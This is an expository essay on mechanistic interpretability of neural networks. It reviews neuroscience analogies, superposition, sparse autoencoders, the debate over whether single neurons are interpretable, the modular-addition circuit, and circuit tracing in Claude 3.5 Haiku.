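In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much researchers can learn with standard neuroscience methods when they have complete access to a system. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulator that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

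Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example by adding two stored numbers) and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead to this description.

They began by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others each stopped two, and another 186 stopped only one. The transistors in this last group do simple jobs, such as forming part of a circuit that adds numbers, and one game happens to need them while starting up. A researcher who saw only the test results might wrongly conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

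The other methods gave similarly mixed results:

| Method | Result | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, some with recognisable jobs | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
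| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some correct links, one false link and one missing link | The method misses much of how the regions interact |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes |

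The methods found real structure, but nobody could have worked out the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions from these results. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data may not be enough to understand brains either. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that brain recordings have improved greatly over the past decade, but that a theory connecting computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive".

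Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that the comparison was unfair. One group's failure to understand a chip doesn't mean a whole field will fail to understand the brain after decades of developing specialised tools. The test was also limited, since the chip only started three games. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more if they could have chosen the exact code the chip was running, or had known that it contained adders and looked for them.

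These are good reasons not to draw gloomy conclusions about neuroscience, but they support the narrower point that access isn't enough for understanding. Jonas and Kording could see everything in the chip, but engineers understand it because they also have the right concepts, such as binary numbers and adders. Nobody knows in advance what the equivalent concepts are for a trained network.

### What access has to be combined with

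The chip study matters for networks because interpretability researchers use many of the same methods. One of their main tools tests whether a simple formula can read a property off a network's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this tool is essentially the same as an established method for analysing brain scans. The review also finds that explanations of language models typically cover only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons, despite researchers' access to the networks.

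A network may not use all the information that researchers can read from it. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Interventions can also mislead. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes "localization illusions", in which an experiment wrongly ties a behaviour to one part of a network. Researchers can sometimes change the same behaviour by editing weights elsewhere.

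Comparing the results of several interventions can help. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to wait before making a movement. Cells on both sides of the brain were active during the wait. Each side might have kept up this activity alone, or the two might have depended on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the normal pattern did not return before the wait ended. Together, these results suggest that either side can keep the plan going and restore the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

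Researchers can run thousands of experiments on identical copies of a network, and they have already used such experiments to identify some circuits in trained networks. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes using networks to find out which of neuroscience's tools work. At a 2026 conference, Olah made a related argument to neuroscientists that if people can't work out language models, which are easier to study, they probably can't work out the brain, according to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). The attendee agreed but thought Olah had misjudged the audience, many of whom want to understand animals rather than intelligent systems in general.

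### Whether brains are easier to read

In *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Quintin Pope argues that brains, despite being so hard to study, are easier to understand than networks in one important way. He imagines aliens handing over a collection of AI systems, some as smart as a rat and some as smart as a person. Nobody can pause, copy or rerun them. Researchers have 1960s technology and at most ten electrodes per system, each much larger than the circuits they want to study. James Olds and Peter Milner worked under roughly these conditions, in which most people would expect little progress, when they found in 1953 that a current in certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963.

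Evolution did not select brains for readability. Pope infers that capable, readable designs must be fairly easy to find, and that engineers who look for them should do better than evolution. Pope admits that selective reporting probably makes the brain results look more impressive than they are.

Pope also suggests reasons why brains might be more readable. Brain cells have relatively few connections, and the need to save energy favours compact computations. Many networks, by contrast, train with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some neurons at each step. If each neuron has a 10% chance of being off, a network must store a concept in at least three neurons to have a 99.9% chance that one of them stays on (1 − 0.1³ = 0.999).

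*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) supports the point about energy. A brain cell can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Suppose two cells must carry two independent quantities, x and y, each ranging from −1 to 1. A cell that carries only x needs an average rate of 1 to avoid going below zero. A cell that carries the mixture (x + y)/√2, which varies by the same amount overall, needs an average of √2, or about 41% more. Giving each cell one quantity therefore uses less energy, and it also makes the cells easier to interpret. Whittington and Dorrell say their broader theory is "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision.

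One commenter on Pope's post objected that finding a reward area provides a clue about a brain without explaining how it works. Pope replied that the two differ in degree. Another commenter worried that such an area only roughly matches what people mean by "reward", and that relying on a similar match to judge a superhuman AI would be dangerous. Pope answered that the argument was only that networks could become much more readable than they are now, and the commenter largely accepted this.

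Other critics think brains are readable for reasons that don't apply to networks. The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, is in much the same place and does much the same job in different people and even different species. Brains can also rewire themselves only to a limited extent, so a person whose brain activity was being monitored probably couldn't hide their fear by moving it to another region. But training can put a function anywhere in a network, spread it out or duplicate it, and a second training run may put it somewhere else.

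The argument about rewiring is weaker than it looks because a typical network's connections are fixed too. Training changes only their strengths, which is enough to produce very different functions. But the point about consistent regions seems right, and it limits what Pope's argument can show. It gives no reason to expect ordinary networks to become readable as they grow, though it suggests that engineers could make them more readable by dividing them into parts with set jobs.

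Pope's comparison is also somewhat out of date. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model in which researchers had amplified an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. This intervention is at least as precise as making a rat seek a current. It weakens Pope's claim that networks lag behind brains, but it gives more reason for optimism about networks.

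### Whether another kind of mind would be easier

The large blocks of weights in a network are matrices, and people who worry about AI sometimes call them "giant inscrutable matrices". They often add that researchers should build AI from something else. In the pseudonymous essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) argues that probably nothing much better exists.

In the essay, 1a3orn claims that intelligence may require huge numbers of simple connected units. Brains work this way, and decades of attempts to program intelligence by hand achieved less than networks did within a few years. 1a3orn thinks matrices are the easiest such systems to study. Computers update them in orderly steps and store them as files that anyone can copy. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and even measuring the strength of one connection could be a major task.

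Like those who argue that a messy world needs a messy model, 1a3orn thinks networks are hard to interpret mostly because of what they have to know, but uses this point to defend matrices. 1a3orn expects any system that predicts text as well as today's language models to be hard to interpret at first, whatever its design. In the same essay, 1a3orn accepts that researchers have not explained the vast majority of the weights in large models.

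The claim about irregular timing is the easiest to doubt. Nobody has built a capable system with irregular timing and tried to interpret it, so there is little evidence either way. Whittington and Dorrell guess that the details of when brain cells fire usually matter little for which algorithms a brain uses. If so, researchers could often ignore those details.

Critics also doubt that the subject matter accounts for all of the difficulty, because networks store information in confusing ways that another design might avoid. One critic imagines a huge team of programmers writing a chatbot by hand, with a chess engine for chess and a long list of facts for everything else. Changing "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada" in that list would consistently change the chatbot's answers and even its poems. Nobody knows whether such a program could match a language model, but if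 it could, it would contain as much knowledge and be much easier to edit.

A reply to 1a3orn's *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* points out that successfully interpreting a network would recover the algorithm it runs. Someone could then presumably write that algorithm in a clearer form, so 1a3orn can't consistently be optimistic about interpretability and think that no clearer form exists. That seems right, but people might still need to train the matrices first to discover the algorithm.

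## Whether single neurons have single meanings

The claim that networks store information in confusing ways is based largely on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If most neurons are polysemantic, researchers can't understand a network by working out what each neuron represents and how the neurons combine. Much of the field came to believe this after 2020 and built its main tools on that belief. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped spread the belief, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence.

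### A neuron for cats and cars

A well-known polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anyone who labelled it a cat detector would misread the network whenever a car appeared, and "cat or car" doesn't seem like a concept a classifier would need.

A second finding in the same network seemed to explain how this could happen. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah, then colleagues at OpenAI, followed the connections of a car feature into later neurons. The connections seemed to spread the feature over a set of neurons that detected dogs, rather than leading to a better car detector. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it.

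This became the standard example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with a simple example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 might mean "chair", and 2 and 3 might mean "bread". With one meaning per neuron, 1,000 neurons can represent 1,000 things, but the same neurons form 499,500 pairs. The drawback is that when a cat sits on a chair, all three neurons fire, which falsely indicates bread as well.

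### Three features in two numbers

A more exact version treats each feature as a direction. Suppose a network has only two internal values, which can be positive or negative, and has to keep track of three features called A, B and C. It can give them arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Here 0.87 stands for √3/2. The network stores the features that are present by adding up their arrows. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored numbers by the matching numbers in that feature's arrow and adding the results. This gives 1 for an arrow read against itself and −0.5 for an arrow read against either of the others. The network then applies max(0, z) to the result z, which replaces negative values with 0.

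| Features present | Stored numbers | A, B, C before the cut | A, B, C after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because the cut removes the false readings for B and C. When A and B are both present, the network recovers each at half strength, because their arrows point partly against each other. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the network recovers none of them.

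So the scheme suits rare features. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are present in only about 1% of the cases where any are present. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57%. In larger networks, the arrows can interfere with each other far less, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many arrows that are almost at right angles.

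Neither of the two stored numbers has a single meaning. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, while the second is 0 for A and has opposite signs for B and C. Someone who studied the numbers one at a time would find them polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. The simplest needs only two features and two neurons. If feature A is stored as (0.71, 0.71) and feature B as (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, because neither feature lines up with a single neuron. But the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and the network stores no more features than it has neurons.

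### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers need to recover the directions before they can study anything else. From 2023 their main tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. The training works like this:

1. Run the original network on some text and record one layer's activations for one *token* (a word or part of a word). Call this list of numbers x.
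2. Turn x into a much longer list, h = max(0, Wx + b), where W and b are the autoencoder's own weights and biases. Each entry in h is the strength of one candidate feature.
3. Try to rebuild x from h. Each candidate feature has a direction d, and the reconstruction is x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ. Many versions also add a constant.
4. Compute the loss below, and adjust W, b and the directions to reduce it.

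L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstruction. The second part penalises active features, with a weight λ that researchers choose. They keep the directions at a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every h and lengthening every d. After training on many tokens, only a few entries in h are active for any one token. Researchers then look up the texts that activate each entry most and try to label it.

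*Methodological disaster zone* explains that the method assumes the network stores at least some of its features as directions that may overlap. Even where that is true, the features it finds depend on the loss formula as well as on the network. If A is present alone at strength 1 in the example above, and the autoencoder gives it strength h, the loss is (1 − h)² + λh. This is smallest at h = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder gives A a strength of 0.9 instead of 1.

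A worse problem arises if A and B often occur together. Their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. The penalty for rebuilding this sum exactly from A and B is 2λ, but the penalty for using a single new entry that points in the same direction is only λ. The formula therefore favors adding a combined feature, "A and B", to the autoencoder's list, even though the network stores the two separately.

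Early results were still encouraging. In a Transformer Circuits Thread article, Anthropic researchers applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion data points, and found features that had specific effects on the output but did not correspond to any single neuron. The median neuron, by contrast, scored 0 on an interpretability scale that went up to 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

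The method also produced features that people could label when it was applied to commercial models. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from this work and responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Other features responded to bugs in computer code, flattery and deception. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an autoencoder on Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with public weights. It released *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* with an interface that let users change the model's behaviour by adjusting features.

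Autoencoders did much worse in practical tests. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using autoencoder features to detect harmful requests. A simple linear formula applied directly to the model's activations did better, and the team moved much of its effort to other research. In the same year Stanford researchers compared ways of making a model talk about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than using autoencoders, as did several methods that need less computation. Goodfire had retired its own interface by February 2026.

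Usefulness would have been good evidence that autoencoders had found the network's own concepts, but in these results the features mostly weren't useful. They could still be meaningful, since a true description of a network isn't necessarily the best tool for every job. Readable labels are weaker evidence than usefulness, partly because features can look interpretable even in a network with random weights.

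### The case that networks are already clean

In an informal essay, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, proposes going back to studying neurons. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that a network's neurons are mostly legible, so researchers can study them directly without training a second network to untangle them.

Cammarata first takes back the two classic examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Later neurons could combine the shape with other evidence, such as fur or wheels, to tell the two apart. In the second example, the car among the dogs, Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses the combination, so nothing was hidden there. It was the only circuit of its kind that Olah and Cammarata published, and Cammarata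 knows of no others since.

The V shape is a plausible explanation, but it needs testing on new pictures, because someone determined to find a property that two things share will usually find one. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should also respond to them on objects other than cats and cars, and it should not respond to a cat's face when the shape is hidden.

The essay's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look even worse. Engineers have since improved network designs to help deep layers learn. With these improvements and the same network size and training data, Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

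Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large network had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, the small ones should have mixed unrelated things together instead.

This is fairly strong evidence that a vision network of that size doesn't need arbitrary mixtures. Its implications for the original InceptionV1, which had messy late layers, are less clear. To study those layers, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed the least legible neurons as they developed. They seemed to take on related concepts rather than unrelated ones.

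Cammarata calls this pattern *recursive generalization* and compares it to a branch that puts out smaller branches. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions, although each step in its history makes sense. Under superposition, it would be close to arbitrary which things share a neuron. If recursive generalization is responsible, those things are related, and researchers can learn something about the network by studying how.

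For language models, Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two *poles*. It estimates that

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,
- another 7% or so have two related jobs, and
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

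By comparison, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so the difference can't be attributed to cleaner networks alone.

Cammarata warns readers not to rely on the percentages, because they depend on what counts as "one thing" (for instance, whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two) and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, but also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines of the period. An automated tool assigned this neuron unrelated functions, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In the small samples of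 neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted.

Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look better than it is. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one meaning each, but a person who wants to understand the neuron still has to learn both meanings.

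One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, *Media Monitor* reports, while Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounted to little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. "Hunch" is too weak a word for the evidence from the retrained vision networks. It seems fairer for the language models, where the essay gave a preliminary audit, with a technical paper promised.

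### Measurements on language models

That paper appeared in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model from the same family. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called a router picks a few experts for each token.

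Tigges and colleagues found that most expert-neuron activations hardly matter. When they set the weakest 92.2% to zero at every step, the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output, and found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest. They grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

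They also tested whether short descriptions of neurons, written by AI agents, could predict what the neurons do. Given only the description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they disabled the neuron and replaced it with a simulation based on the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

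The last of these tests is the most impressive, because a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce a record activation. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Random text rarely resembles the text that activates a neuron, so even a loose description such as "something about American geography" could do well. A harder test would be to tell "Colorado" from "Utah".

Research from outside Goodfire, some of it earlier, supports the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared how many neurons and how many autoencoder features a circuit needs to account for a model's behaviour. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features. This weakens one of the main reasons for using autoencoders, which require additional training and reproduce the original activations only approximately.

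In one task, the model had to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys are" and "the key is". A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control its behaviour. Another task required two steps of reasoning, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that handled single steps, such as the step from city to state, and changed the model's answer by intervening on them. These results are about how many neurons a circuit needs, and don't require each neuron to have only one meaning.

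Researchers disagree partly because some study a neuron's input and others study its output. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. An active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the stream, multiplied by its activation. Most earlier research examined which texts activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what the neuron adds to the stream.

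Shone and Dunlap's opening example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to a question about the author of the Bible's fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", though the questions have almost nothing else in common. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

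That figure doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, since the neuron can't do both at once. Still, the John neuron shows how easily someone who looks only at inputs could mistake a neuron with one function for a polysemantic one.

Neurons are also somewhat useful in practice. In *Part 2* of the same work, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that detect harmful text. These neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness that autoencoders share.

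The most detailed challenge so far concerns scale. For *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

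| Model family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline number leaves something out. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has one expert that is always on, and they left it untouched. With that expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the figure down to 12%.

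Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look so selective partly because a router sorts the tokens before they reach each expert. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a study of twelve models, found that units in such models tend to respond to one concept at a time, and that the effect is stronger when the model uses fewer experts at once. But when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two models with a simple clustering method instead of the router, ordinary neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. inneratom-ai has also not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

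### From labels to computations

Even if the claim held and researchers could label nearly every neuron, they would not know how the network works, because that also depends on how the network combines the neurons' outputs. In the two-unit network, for example, changing the weight of −2 to −1 changes the function it computes from "exactly one" to ordinary "or", but both hidden units keep the same labels.

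Reading the combinations is harder in a large network, where superposition may reappear in the residual stream. All the layers of a language model write to this stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even if the connections between them remain hard to read.

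In the example of the three arrows, suppose one neuron writes A to the stream and a later neuron reads B. Nothing in the network's task connects A with B, but their arrows overlap, so the effective weight between the two neurons is −0.5. Someone reading the weights might conclude that the network uses A to suppress B. Turner, Wu and Batson call such connections *interference weights* in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), and define them as either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that these weights could make a computation hard to interpret even if researchers had found a perfect set of features. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

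The number of neurons is also a problem. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. If each had a short, accurate label and a person could read one every five seconds, reading them all would take about 400 hours. Lillicrap and Kording's demand for a description compact enough to reason with applies here too. The circuit of about 100 neurons for verb agreement is much more manageable, but it explains only one narrow behavior, while the 286,000 neurons support everything the model does with that token.

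Facts may be an intermediate case. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. With some patience, a person could therefore follow how the model recalls the fact.

This distinction explains how well-informed people can give such different numbers. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, *Media Monitor* reports. Cammarata's 90% is about what single neurons do, so both numbers could be roughly right. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. That seems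 reasonable for anyone whose main worry was already how the parts combine, though the evidence from several groups should be a larger update for someone who thought the parts had no meanings.

One of the original aims of interpretability, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tried. A neuron's label can be accurate on nearly all text and still be a poor guide to these situations. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a second, rare role involving tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would pass most tests, because most test passages would never bring out the second role. Someone checking a model for rare but dangerous behaviour would be looking for the kind of role that this label leaves out.

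## What has been explained so far, and how explanations are checked

In some small networks, researchers have not only labelled the parts but also worked out how the network computes its output. One well-known example is a network that does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Hours on a clock add this way, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

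### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The network had 512 neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it must have learned a general method.

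The method places numbers around a circle. For addition modulo a prime number P, it works like this:

1. Pick a whole number k and let w = 2πk/P. Turn each number n into the angle wn, stored as the pair cos(wn) and sin(wn). As n increases, both values rise and fall in waves, and k sets their frequency.
2. Combine the pairs for the inputs a and b into the pair for a + b:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
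   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Do this for several values of k, add up the scores, and choose the c with the highest total.

The right answer scores highest because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle w(a+b−c) is k(a+b−c)/P turns. Since P is prime and doesn't divide k, this is a whole number only if P divides a+b−c. The only such c from 0 to P−1 is the remainder when a+b is divided by P.

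Here is 5 + 4 modulo 7, starting with k = 1. Each step around the circle is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and the number 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives

- cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22
- sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

This is the position of the number 2 on the circle. The table shows the scores for each possible answer, along with those for k = 2 and k = 3.

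| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single wave is enough to find the right answer here, but relying on one would be risky with 113 numbers, because the runner-up would score 0.998. Waves of different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding them makes the right answer stand out. The trained network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

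Nanda and colleagues first noticed waves throughout the network's weights and activations. To check that the network really depended on them, they replaced or removed parts of it:

- They replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple wave formulas. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.
- They removed each of the five frequencies from the output in turn. The loss rose significantly every time.
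- They removed everything from the output except the components at the five frequencies. The loss *fell* by 70%.
- They removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five cosines and five sines. The network then did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

This is among the best explanations of a trained network, because it's short enough to learn and correctly predicts what happens when someone breaks the network in particular ways. It also helped explain the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the wave method had started to form after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came while training was removing what the network had memorised.

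The wave formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, so the explanation isn't quite complete. It also doesn't cover every network that learns the task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later researchers found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms.

Attempts to extend the explanation also ran into problems. Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks called group operations, which also includes combining two ways of shuffling a list. Three teams studied these tasks in small networks with great care. Barez and colleagues recount that the first team proposed a general explanation, the second argued that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and the third showed that both were incomplete.

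### Tracing one answer in a large model

Nobody has explained a large language model this fully. *Circuit tracing*, a method Anthropic published in 2025, is meant only to explain how a model arrived at one particular answer.

Suppose someone gives Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continues with "Austin". It could produce the same output either by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

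In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a replacement model that is easier to read. A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. The researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the layers of neurons. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it is given. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

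In a test that left out the easiest tokens, the replacement for a small 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in only about 50% of cases. So for each prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrections guarantee that the replacement's output exactly matches the original's, so this match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

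The next step is to draw a graph of how the active features affect each other. With the attention patterns and a few other quantities fixed, the effect of feature s on a later feature t is

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it adds 1 to the total that determines whether "Texas" becomes active. A full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the least important parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the features and connection points but explains only 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand to make it readable.

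*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Dallas prompt. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that push the model to name a capital. Both paths lead to features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the "Texas" step, so both guesses about the model were partly right.

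A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" features | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" features | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" features and activate "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

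The California features came from a similar prompt about Oakland. The last result is the most convincing because the experiment changed only the state and the model supplied the matching capital. That would be hard to explain if the model relied entirely on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. The method used for these interventions guarantees that some effects of one feature on another will match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output. They also suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is more drastic than switching them off and may put the model into a state it would never normally reach.

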